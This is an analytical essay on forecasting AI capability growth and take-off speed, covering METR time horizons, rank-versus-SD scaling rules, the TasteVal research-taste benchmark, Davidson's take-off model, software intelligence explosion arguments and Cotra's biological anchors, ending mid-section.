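The best-known measurements of AI performance on long tasks come from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the horizon for software tasks was 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the horizon was about a work week for GPT-6 Astra and other recent models, and was doubling every 3.6 months.

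Task length grew 600-fold, from 4 minutes to 40 hours. In Ho and colleagues' capability data, one OOM of effective compute makes tasks about four times as long, so this growth corresponds to 4.6 OOMs, or about 1.3 a year since GPT-4. That is close to the 1.4 a year that their data imply for effective compute. The two figures aren't independent, because the relationship between compute and task length was fitted to task lengths, but the growth in task length doesn't require a steep slope.

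The horizon is much shorter for users who need reliability. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimates for leading models earlier in 2026 as at least 16 hours at 50% success and 3 to 4 hours at 80%, at least a four- or fivefold gap. If the chance of a fatal mistake were the same every minute, the gap would be 3.1-fold, so compounding errors might explain much of the observed gap. On the same assumption, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of only 14 minutes.

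The estimates for long tasks are rough. Lee notes that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had measured how long humans took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

Horizons also depend on the type of work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's original tasks can be scored automatically, involve no other people and rarely punish mistakes. METR's update of November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, added more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than humans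 at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that horizons are much shorter in real work than on benchmarks. It adds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

### Heavy-tailed returns

In some work, the best people produce far more than those who are merely good. Redwood Research thinks AI research is like this, and concludes that returns to ability probably don't start to diminish right at the top of the human range.

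One possible reason is that research output depends on several skills whose effects multiply. If someone is 1.5 times as good as a colleague at each of five skills (choosing problems, designing experiments, running them, interpreting the results and persuading others), their output is about 7.6 times as large, even though no single skill is extraordinary.

The essay *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* makes the bolder claim that Einstein reasoned only somewhat better than the other leading physicists but achieved far more. According to the essay, physicists still rejected his theory of light quanta after Robert Millikan's experiments confirmed its predictions. The 1921 Nobel Prize honored his law of the photoelectric effect but not the theory of light quanta behind it. Einstein therefore seems to have been years ahead of the field.

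One reader of the essay made the good objection that anyone slightly ahead of everyone else will find a lot of undiscovered physics, so those discoveries reveal almost nothing about absolute ability. If the next person would have found a theory five years later, the discoverer gets all the credit but has only brought the theory forward by five years. A second reader doubted that Einstein's advantage was raw brainpower, and credited his creativity and willingness to pursue unfashionable ideas. If so, Einstein may have been far ahead in the abilities that mattered, and his achievements wouldn't show that a small lead is enough.

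Credit is therefore probably more heavy-tailed than contribution. When a company is competing for a patent or trading against rivals, being first may matter most, and a slightly better AI could win most of the rewards. Society gains less from the same lead if someone else would soon have made the discovery anyway.

### Rank and SDs beyond the best human

Redwood Research has two rules for the effect of a tenfold increase in effective compute. An AI's rank improves 20-fold under the first, and its ability rises by 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) under the second. The two rules give increasingly different results above the top of the human range. The table starts with an AI 4 SDs above the median in a profession of two million people, which makes it about 63rd best.

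| OOMs gained | By rank | The same in SDs | By SDs | The same in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63rd | 4.0 | 4.0 | 63rd |
| 1 | 3rd | 4.7 | 5.2 | best of 5 Earths |
| 2 | best of 6 Earths | 5.2 | 6.4 | best of about 6,400 Earths |
| 3 | best of about 130 Earths | 5.8 | 7.6 | best of about 34 million Earths |
| 6 | best of about 1 million Earths | 7.1 | 11.2 | best of more than $10^{22}$ Earths |

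The rules start to give different results at about the level of the best human, because the bell curve thins out faster and faster. The fraction of people better than the AI shrinks by the same factor with every OOM under the rank rule, but by a factor that grows with each OOM under the SD rule.

Redwood Research tests the rules on Go. It guesses that the best Go program trainable today with $10^{25}$ FLOP would be 3 to 8 OOMs past the point where programs overtook the best human, and would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. Under the rank rule, reaching that level takes about 7 OOMs, so the rule probably underestimates progress well above the human range. The table is more useful for the first OOM or two, where the rules differ by about 1 SD, than for the last row, where the SD rule gives a value beyond the likely limit of human variation.

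### From SDs to research taste

To find out what those SDs are worth, one has to convert them into output. The AI Futures Model, a forecasting model that the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, does this for research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. It assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 SDs above the median, gets 3.7 times as much value from the same experiments as the median researcher. Each SD multiplies taste by the same factor, so someone $z$ SDs above the median has taste of

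$$T = 3.7^{z/3.1} \approx 1.5^z$$

An AI's $z$ rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. At a slope of 1.2, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies taste by about 1.7. At a slope of 4, it multiplies taste by about 5.4. This tail is much less heavy than the story about Einstein suggests.

The evidence for a constant factor per SD is thin. The modellers surveyed 12 people about how much better top researchers are than those at the 50th and 90th percentiles. They compared the gain per SD from the 90th percentile to the top with the gain per SD from the median to the top. If the factor were constant, the ratio would be 1, and the median answers gave 1.01 for a population of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 for a population of 100. The assumption therefore fits these 12 people's opinions within the human range, but the survey did not measure researchers' actual output.

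Extrapolation is harder to defend. By this formula, someone 9 SDs above the median would have almost 50 times the median researcher's taste, and one reader of the model said they had no idea whether that was right. The model includes a ceiling on taste, so growth eventually falls below the exponential curve. The choice between rank and SDs also matters here. Ignoring the ceiling, the AI's taste after the 6 OOMs in the last table would be about 2.4 times the best human's under the rank rule and 14 times under the SD rule.

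### Measuring taste directly

*TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn, measures taste by experiment instead of relying on opinions. It has eight research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent writes the code and is the same in every run. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, an AI processor. The researchers recruited 24 experts to attempt the tasks under the same conditions and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. If a model needs 20 hours to match a score that took the expert 40, its compute multiplier is 2.

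GPT-4 had a multiplier of 0.03 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months afterwards. But the quality of their final results, relative to the expert's, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear acceleration.

The gap between these trends may partly reflect diminishing returns to experiments. Suppose a researcher's score rises with the fourth root of the compute they use. Raising the score by 19% then takes twice as much compute, so this modest improvement in results counts as a doubling in efficiency. Whether the acceleration matters depends on whether a laboratory values reaching today's results sooner or getting better final results.

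If each SD multiplies taste by 1.5, as in the AI Futures Model, a doubling is worth 1.6 SDs. With effective compute growing by 1.4 OOMs a year, this gives a rough slope of about 1 SD per OOM on the trend before December 2025 and nearly 5 on the trend since. The newer figure could mean that the slope has become much steeper or that effective compute is growing much faster. It seems at least as likely that human experts differ in efficiency on these tasks by far more than the model assumes.

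The models succeeded without Einstein-like originality. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to classify 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature, nor any among the human submissions. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant, and Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see how much the result varied by chance.

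On four tasks, the researchers hid the scoring function and gave models only a general description of the goal. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Real research often lacks the clear feedback that a scoring function gives, and *TasteVal* doesn't test the choice of which problems to work on. But an attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for a human expert, so a laboratory could afford to spend much more on each AI attempt.

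### Why large gains in ability may achieve little

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the opposing case in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easy fish first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. Research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on research.

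The decline in drug research is about 7% a year. Researchers 3.7 times as productive as their predecessors would make up for about 18 years of it. That is valuable, but they would have to keep getting better to prevent output from falling again.

Bottlenecks also limit what thinking can achieve. If a tenth of a process can't go any faster, speeding up everything else makes the whole process at most ten times as fast. Factories take time to build, and cells take time to grow. Better judgment can avoid some of these delays by making experiments unnecessary. In *TasteVal*, models predicted the scores of planned experiments, and the best had closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess and the unavoidable error from random variation. Greater ability wouldn't remove that unavoidable error, and a laboratory can't skip an experiment if it doesn't trust the prediction.

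Thorstad also criticises an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers, who thinks that more intelligent systems will be at least proportionately better at designing their successors. Chalmers gives the example of Alan Turing, who in his view was only slightly better at design than an average person, but could design a computer when an average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this example comes from the start of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, so perhaps his advantage in design was not small.

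These arguments are strongest against growth that continues over many orders of magnitude, which is what Thorstad argues against. Thorstad concedes that diminishing research productivity may not severely hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. One more order of magnitude near the human level could therefore have large effects, even if the tenth had almost none.

### Which domains fit which pattern

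Retries work best in mathematics with computer-checked proofs and in programming with good tests. Systems become useful in these fields while they still fail most of the time, and further gains mainly lower the cost and bring harder problems within reach. Running a business without supervision or performing surgery is more like the 20-step task, since many mistakes are hard to undo. In such work, users may see little benefit until reliability is high, and then quickly change how they work.

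Small gains in ability are most likely to have large effects in AI research and theoretical physics, because one good choice of direction can save years of work. A small lead can also bring large gains in markets and legal disputes, but these come mostly from a competitor's losses. The pace of clinical trials and crop breeding depends on how fast bodies and plants respond, so better thinking helps mainly in choosing what to test. More ability adds almost nothing when transcribing clear speech or playing a game that programs have already solved.

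Most professions combine several of these. An AI drug designer might propose molecules far better than any chemist's, and a laboratory could quickly check whether they bind to their target. Testing whether a drug helps patients would still take years, although better candidates would mean fewer failed trials.

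## What the slope implies for the speed of take-off

Forecasting take-off speed from a slope also requires knowing how much ability AI still has to gain and how fast effective compute is growing. Davidson combined these in a 2023 framework, in which take-off starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that automating a task would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised it. AI at the starting point could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy, which is a fifth of what workers earn, since they earn roughly half of the world's $100 trillion output.

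Davidson calls the distance between the two points the effective FLOP gap. It is the ratio of the effective compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks to the effective compute needed for AI that can do 20% of them. The length of take-off is then roughly

$$\text{years} \approx \frac{\text{effective FLOP gap in OOMs}}{\text{growth of effective compute in OOMs per year}}$$

### The size of the gap

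Davidson's best guess is 4 OOMs, with anything from 1 to 8 plausible. The evidence is indirect. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that crossing the gap might take two more improvements as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. That would take about 90,000 times as much compute, or about 5 OOMs. Scores on language benchmarks also suggested that models would need about 4 OOMs more compute to solve some benchmarks than others, and the tasks in an economy vary more than benchmarks do.

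Evidence from human brains suggests a smaller gap, of about 2 orders of magnitude. Davidson expects a tenfold larger brain to add 120 IQ points, which seems enough to go from doing 20% of tasks to doing all of them.

The gap could also be larger than 5 OOMs. Perhaps AI can learn the easiest 20% of tasks from exercises that last seconds, but can learn the rest only from projects that last weeks. A month is about 260,000 times as long as ten seconds, so the same number of practice attempts would take over 5 OOMs more compute.

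Practical difficulties with automating part of a job lower the estimate. If reorganising the work is so awkward that firms wait for AI that can do nearly the whole job, AI that can readily do 20% of tasks will already be close to doing all of them.

The slope affects the size of the gap. If the two ends are 120 IQ points, or 8 SDs, apart, the gap is 8 OOMs at a slope of 1 SD per OOM and 2 OOMs at a slope of 4. Davidson's best guess corresponds to a slope of 2. But this treats ability as a single quantity. If AI goes from hopeless to expert at any given task within one OOM, but masters the hardest tasks 4 OOMs after the easiest fifth, the gap is 4 OOMs even though the slope on every task is very steep. A steep slope shortens take-off only if AI masters most tasks at around the same time. The evidence from language models reflects this unevenness across tasks and the evidence from brains mostly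 doesn't, so the larger estimates of the gap seem more credible.

### Crossing the gap

The effective compute in the largest training run depends on how much developers spend on it, how much compute a dollar buys, and how efficient the algorithms are. Davidson expected investment to speed up once AI could automate about 6% of tasks. After that, global spending on AI compute would double every three years or so, compute per dollar would double about as often at first and then more often, and algorithmic efficiency would double every 2.2 years. Together, these would add about 0.4 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year.

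Developers can also devote a larger share of the world's AI chips to a single training run, which brings a one-off gain. A tenfold rise in that share covers 1 OOM of a 4 OOM gap. The remaining 3 OOMs take 7.5 years at 0.4 OOMs a year, so take-off lasts about 8 years, at an average of 0.5 OOMs a year. With a gap of 2 OOMs, the same gain covers half, and the rest takes 2.5 years, so halving the gap shortens take-off by two thirds.

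These figures assume that nobody uses AI to speed up the work. If AI automates half of the tasks in a research field, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles the field's output. Output can rise further because AI can do its own half in much greater quantities than people did, until the human half holds everything up. Davidson's best guess about the strength of that bottleneck implies that automating a fraction $x$ of tasks raises output by a factor between

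$$\frac{1}{1-x} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{(1-x)^3}$$

Most of the speed-up comes late in take-off. Automating a fifth of the tasks raises output by a factor of 1.25 to 2, automating half by 2 to 8, and automating three quarters by 4 to 64.

In Davidson's full simulation, crossing a gap of 4 OOMs takes about 12 years with human investment alone, because the simulation includes delays that the simple calculation leaves out. Automation cuts this to about 5 years. Davidson then ran the simulation 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs, and redrew any set of values that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This lowered the median gap to 3.3 OOMs. In some runs, AI research was also easier to automate than other work. The median take-off lasted about 3 years, and 80% lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

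Davidson's personal estimate has the same median but a wider range, from 0.3 to 20 years. The range allows for sudden jumps in capability at the short end and practical delays at the long end, such as the time needed to gather training data and find new work for people whose tasks AI has taken over.

### Faster growth since 2023

Effective compute has grown much faster than Davidson assumed. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that larger training runs and better algorithms increase it more than tenfold a year. Anthropic informally estimates that techniques applied after pretraining, such as teaching a model to use tools, may add another factor of three.

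The table gives the time to cross a gap at each of these rates and at the two rates implied by Ho and colleagues' benchmark data. The first row includes Davidson's one-off gain of 1 OOM.

| Source of growth rate | OOMs per year | Years for 2 OOMs | Years for 4 OOMs | Years for 8 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, without automation | 0.4 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, pretraining only | 1.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 7.3 |
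| Ho and colleagues, whole period | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, with later techniques | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Ho and colleagues, after April 2024 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.4 |

At recent rates, AI would cross a gap of 4 OOMs in two to four years, about as fast as in Davidson's simulations with automation. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that GPT-2 and GPT-4 differ by 5 to 6 OOMs of effective training compute, which developers covered in about four years. AI already contributes to recent growth, so applying Davidson's whole speed-up from automation to these rates would count part of that speed-up twice.

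Data from Anthropic provide a rough check on the automation formula. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Anthropic calculates that its model Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August and contributes to more than 90%. If $x$ is 0.26, Davidson's formula gives a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.5. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which would make the speed-up from AI alone about 1.7.

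The agreement is loose, because leading a piece of work isn't the same as automating it and METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. But the data fit the idea that partial automation already speeds up progress noticeably.

### Objections to Davidson's model

One critic examined the code behind the simulations and found that raising the compute requirement for the hardest tasks can, oddly, lower it for the easiest. Suppose we learn that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times as much compute as we thought, but learn nothing new about the easiest 20%. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, this raises the requirement for full automation from $10^{36}$ to $10^{39}$ FLOP and leaves the requirement for 20% at $10^{32}$. But the code also lowers the requirement for automating 5% of tasks from about $10^{30.6}$ to $10^{29.5}$ FLOP, so the wave of investment starts about two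 and a half years earlier.

This happens because the code calculates the requirement for every level of automation by stretching or squeezing one fixed curve. If the top of the curve moves up while the 20% point stays where it is, the bottom has to move down. But if we discovered that AI needs far more training to run a company, we would learn little about how hard it is to automate simple customer service. The critic wrote an alternative version in which the easy tasks keep their requirements, so the timing of early automation no longer depends on the hardest tasks.

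The critic also doubts Davidson's broader conclusion that take-off won't last more than ten years unless full automation is very hard. Suppose the easy tasks have plenty of training data but the later ones don't. AI might automate the first 20% quickly and then stall, and disappointed investors might cut their spending. Take-off would then be slow even if full automation needed only modest compute. Davidson acknowledges that the model leaves out data, but the simulations can't show how much difference this makes.

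These are good reasons not to take the median of 3 years too seriously. They weaken the basic calculation less, because anyone can redo it by dividing their own estimate of the gap by their estimate of the growth rate.

### When AI improves AI research

Once AI can do all of AI research, better AI means more or better researchers, who make still better AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) asks whether this loop would keep accelerating with a fixed amount of hardware. In its imaginary laboratory, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two researchers.

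Good ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes more papers than the last. If the second doubling takes 6 papers, the two researchers need three months. If the third takes 18, the four researchers then available need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes only 3 papers and the third takes 4.5, the second lasts one and a half months and the third just over one month. If this pattern continued, there would be infinitely many doublings within eight months. Physical limits would stop it well before that, but nobody knows how far above human level those limits are.

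The general condition is that each doubling of cumulative research must more than double the efficiency of the software. If software doubles $r$ times for each doubling of research, each doubling in efficiency takes

$$2^{1/r-1}$$

times as long as the one before. The loop accelerates if $r$ is above 1. Suppose that the first doubling takes a month. With an $r$ of 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. With an $r$ of 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the loop is fizzling out, yet software still becomes about 30 times as efficient within a year.

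Forethought cites estimates of $r$ from several fields. For image recognition, the median estimate is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Other central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess and 1.1 for linear programming, a method for finding the best way to allocate resources. Forethought raises its overall range to between 1 and 4 because these figures omit some improvements made after training and most gains in AI's capabilities, as opposed to its efficiency.

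### Where the slope enters the loop

The imaginary laboratory uses its gains only to run more researchers. A real one could also train more capable researchers, and the slope determines how much more capable they would be. Redwood Research's rule gives three times as many copies per OOM, each running 1.25 times as fast, or 3.75 times as much labour. Suppose that each SD of ability also makes a researcher's work 1.5 times as valuable, as in the AI Futures Model's treatment of research taste. At a slope of $s$, one OOM then multiplies research effort by $3.75 \times 1.5^s$. The loop accelerates if

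$$r \times \log_{10}(3.75 \times 1.5^s) > 1$$

where $r$ now counts only gains in effective compute.

| Slope (SDs per OOM) | Increase in research effort per OOM | Lowest $r$ at which the loop accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.6-fold | 1.5 |
| 1.2 | 6.1-fold | 1.3 |
| 4 | 19-fold | 0.8 |

If $r$ is 1.4, the estimate for image recognition, the loop dies out at a slope of 0.5, barely accelerates at 1.2 and accelerates strongly at 4. The calculation is rough because it treats doubling the value of a researcher's work as equivalent to adding a second researcher, and two researchers often duplicate each other's work. Still, it shows that an explosion doesn't strictly require a steep slope, and that a steep slope makes an explosion possible even when new ideas are hard to find.

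### Limited compute for experiments

The estimates of $r$ come from decades when researchers' compute for experiments grew every year. If hardware stops growing, software may improve much more slowly. If every useful finding requires one large experiment, for example, and a laboratory's computers can run ten a month, the laboratory will get at most ten findings a month, whether it employs a thousand researchers or a billion. For this reason, Forethought lowers its range for $r$ to between 0.5 and 2. If the estimate of 1.4 also fell by half, to 0.7, the loop would fizzle out at all three slopes in the table, although only narrowly at a slope of 4.

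Fixed hardware might also make new ideas harder to find. In the past, each increase in computing power let researchers look for algorithms that work only at the new scale, starting with the easiest to find. Researchers with fixed hardware would have to keep searching at the same scale.

There are ways around the shortage. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and small experiments can often predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers could also check each experiment for mistakes in advance and stop it as soon as the result was clear.

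The slope matters more when compute is scarce. Extra copies of a researcher help little when every processor is busy, but a better researcher can still choose more informative experiments.

Training time is another possible bottleneck, because the loop can't complete a cycle in days if each new model takes months to train. But developers can use part of any efficiency gain to shorten training. After a 30-fold gain, for example, they could train a model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

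The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, whereas METR found that the models were improving only about twice as fast. The gap may be because experiments and other slow steps hold back the research. But the productivity figures come from informal polls and interviews, and people may overestimate how much AI helps them. The latest productivity gains may also not have reached finished models yet.

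METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### The first year after full automation

Redwood Research defines full automation of AI research as the point where a company could remove all but five or ten of the people working on it and slow progress by less than 5%. Its median estimate is that AI would then make about five years of progress in one year, if the company went as fast as it could. At the recent rate of 1.2 OOMs of effective compute a year, that is 6 OOMs.

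At the start of that year, Redwood imagines 20,000 AI researchers working in parallel at 50 times human speed, each about as good as the tenth-best human in the field. Together they do the work of a million people. After 6 OOMs, about 20 million of them work at 200 times human speed, equivalent to 4 billion people.

Each of them would also be more capable. At Redwood's slope of 1.2 SDs per OOM, 6 OOMs would add 7.2 SDs. The table repeats the calculation with other slopes for a profession where the AI starts 4 SDs above the median and 1 SD below the best human. It assumes that the 6 OOMs arrive at a steady pace.

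| Slope (SDs per OOM) | Gain in the first year | Position at the end (SDs above the median) | Time to match the best human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 SDs | 7 | 4 months |
| 1.2 | 7.2 SDs | 11.2 | 7 weeks |
| 4 | 24 SDs | 28 | 15 days |

The AI ends the year near the likely limit of human variation at a slope of 0.5, and so far past it at a slope of 4 that a number of SDs no longer means much. But it passes the best human within months in every row. Even at the gentlest slope, there are also a thousand times as many copies, each running four times as fast as before. The slope therefore greatly affects how capable AI is at the end of the year, but has much less effect on whether people have years to adjust.

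Redwood Research also estimates the gain without using effective compute. Suppose that AI took two years to go from the level of an AI company's median employee to that of its best few researchers, a gap of about 3 SDs. Another five years of progress would then add 2.5 times that gap, or 7.5 SDs. If AI's own help had produced three years of normal progress in those two years, the gain would be only 5 SDs. The years are invented, but once AI has crossed the gap, anyone who knows how long it took can use the real figure.

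The 6 OOMs are probably the weakest part of the projection, because they would require progress to be five times as fast as normal. So far, METR has observed a factor of about two with partial automation. If the loop brought only 2 OOMs in the first year, the gain would be 2.4 SDs at a slope of 1.2 and 8 SDs at a slope of 4. But according to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt, who made the projection for Redwood, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. That underestimate makes the projection look less extreme than it did.

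Davidson similarly expects AI to go from matching human professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks to surpassing humans very significantly at nearly everything in under a year. AI at the first level would multiply the labour going into software research by more than ten. Software efficiency already doubles about once a year, so with that much more labour the next doubling might take a month or less.

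### Gradual take-off

Paul Christiano expects a more gradual transition, which he defines as world output doubling over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output now takes about 24 years to double. If each doubling took half as long as the last, the sequence would be 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 years, and people would live through a long period of extraordinary growth before the most extreme phase. A drop in the doubling time from 8 years straight to 1 would skip that period.

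According to Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, no doubling of world output since the year 1100 has been more than 2.7 times as fast as the one before. Christiano's best guess in 2017 was that this ratio would be about 2 during the transition to advanced AI. Davidson expects it to reach 3 or 4 a couple of times, and puts the chance that it will exceed 8 at some point at more than 20%.

The economy could change gradually even if the slope is steep, because output also depends on factories, machines and permission to use AI. Davidson guesses that unlimited human-level AI with no additional physical capital would raise world output only about sixfold, although it would speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. Regulation would spread the effects over decades if companies gradually worked around it, but could make them more sudden if it kept AI out of the economy until AI was very advanced.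 Economic growth is therefore a poor warning sign of advances in capability.

Davidson mostly agrees with Christiano that developers won't leave many large, easy improvements unmade. He gives about a 6% chance that AI will jump ahead by more than ten years of normal progress somewhere around the human range.

### A sudden take-off from a new method

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues for a much more abrupt take-off that doesn't rely on AI improving itself. Byrnes thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core, which language models lack and which the human brain shows is possible. Humans learned farming, science and rocketry with the same brain design, which is small enough to fit in the genome. Once someone discovers the equivalent algorithm, Byrnes expects it to reach human level with about the computing power of a single gaming computer. Training it would take a thousandth of the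 compute used to train language models in 2022.

Byrnes also expects very little further research between the first impressive results and superintelligence, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work over 0 to 2 years. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing. A method that has to work things out for itself would look unimpressive for a long time, particularly next to language models, and would attract attention only when it could do things they can't. By then, Byrnes argues, it would have nearly all the necessary parts. Anyone who expects a slower transition has to name something that would hold the method back from then on, and Byrnes can't see what it would be.

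One critic, who expects a slope of about 1.2, replied that inefficiency would slow take-off. The first working version of a new method would probably need far more compute than the brain, perhaps 1,000 times as much. Someone would therefore reach human level on a huge computer cluster, probably more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. Developers could also combine early versions with language models, which would make them useful sooner. A simple core doesn't guarantee quick progress either. The critic says a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but that core took many years of research to develop.

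The speed of take-off depends mainly on how much compute the first human-level version needs, and less on the slope. Going from a skilled human, 2 SDs above the median, to 7.5 SDs takes 24 times as much compute at a slope of 4, and about 38,000 times as much at 1.2. If human level needs only one gaming processor, a large AI company could probably afford either increase almost immediately. If human level first arrives on the world's largest cluster, a factor of 24 might take a year or two to obtain, and a factor of 38,000 would take several years at recent growth rates.

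Another reader argued from evolution. Natural selection keeps only changes that help at each step, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many separate innovations, each useful without the later ones. If there are 20 and researchers have to find them one at a time, they might have human-level AI after the first few and still need years to find the rest. A third reader objected that engineers don't have to follow evolution's order. Steam engines developed from simpler machines that worked, but if someone copies a modern one part by part, it may not run until the last part is in place. AI could develop this way, but only if researchers found the parts in an unlucky order, and there would still be no reason to expect the last part to be easy to find.

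Byrnes also predicted that language models would remain ordinary research tools, like programming software. METR's finding that AI probably causes most of the acceleration at Anthropic counts against that, though people still direct the research. The finding also makes another route to a sudden take-off more plausible, in which language models help to find the new method. Byrnes considered this possibility and thought it would make little difference to what happened after the discovery.

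## What the slope implies for compute-based timelines

Take-off forecasts start from AI that is already close to human level. Biological anchors are an attempt to date its arrival.

### The biological anchors method

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did if many copies of it were running.

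The calculation starts from Cotra's estimate that the human brain does about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. Cotra guesses that an AI model would need ten times as much, or about $10^{16}$ FLOP per subjective second, because its design would probably be worse. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which for a language model is three or four words. An ordinary neural network that used $10^{16}$ FLOP per subjective second would have around $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters.

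The compute needed for training is then

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

Here $F$ is the FLOP per subjective second and $K P^{\alpha}$ is the number of training examples, which grows with the number of parameters $P$. The effective horizon length, $H$, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback within a second, while one that runs research projects might not get any for months. With $10^{16}$ FLOP per subjective second and about $2 \times 10^{13}$ examples, training takes $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP if the horizon is one second and almost $2 \times 10^{34}$ if it is a day.

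Cotra considered horizons from one second to several years plausible and called this the biggest source of uncertainty. The forecast therefore combines six anchors. Epoch AI summarises their weights and median requirements, all for the methods of 2020:

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
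| Short horizon | brain-sized network, feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
| Genome | as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | brain-sized network, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Long horizon | brain-sized network, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | $10^{37}$ | 20% |
| Evolution | all animal brains since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

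The last 10% of the weight covers the possibility that all six are far too low.

The lifetime anchor starts with a brain that does $10^{15}$ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or $10^{24}$ FLOP in total. Cotra raised this by several orders of magnitude because AI systems need much more experience than people do. GPT-3, for example, learned from about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes. For the evolution anchor, Cotra guessed that about $10^{21}$ of our ancestors were alive at any time, and that the average one had a nervous system like a tiny worm's, doing $10^4$ FLOP per second. Over $10^{16}$ seconds, this comes to $10^{41}$ FLOP.

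Next, Cotra projected what developers could afford. Better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three years, up to a limit. The price of compute would halve every two and a half years. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. These trends add about 0.4 OOMs of effective compute a year. GPT-3 took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP in 2020, which is 11 OOMs below the medium-horizon median, so reaching that anchor would take about 28 years at that rate. The full calculation gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. Davidson's take-off model uses the same training requirements but adds larger budgets and help from AI, and gives a median of 2043.

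### Where the slope enters

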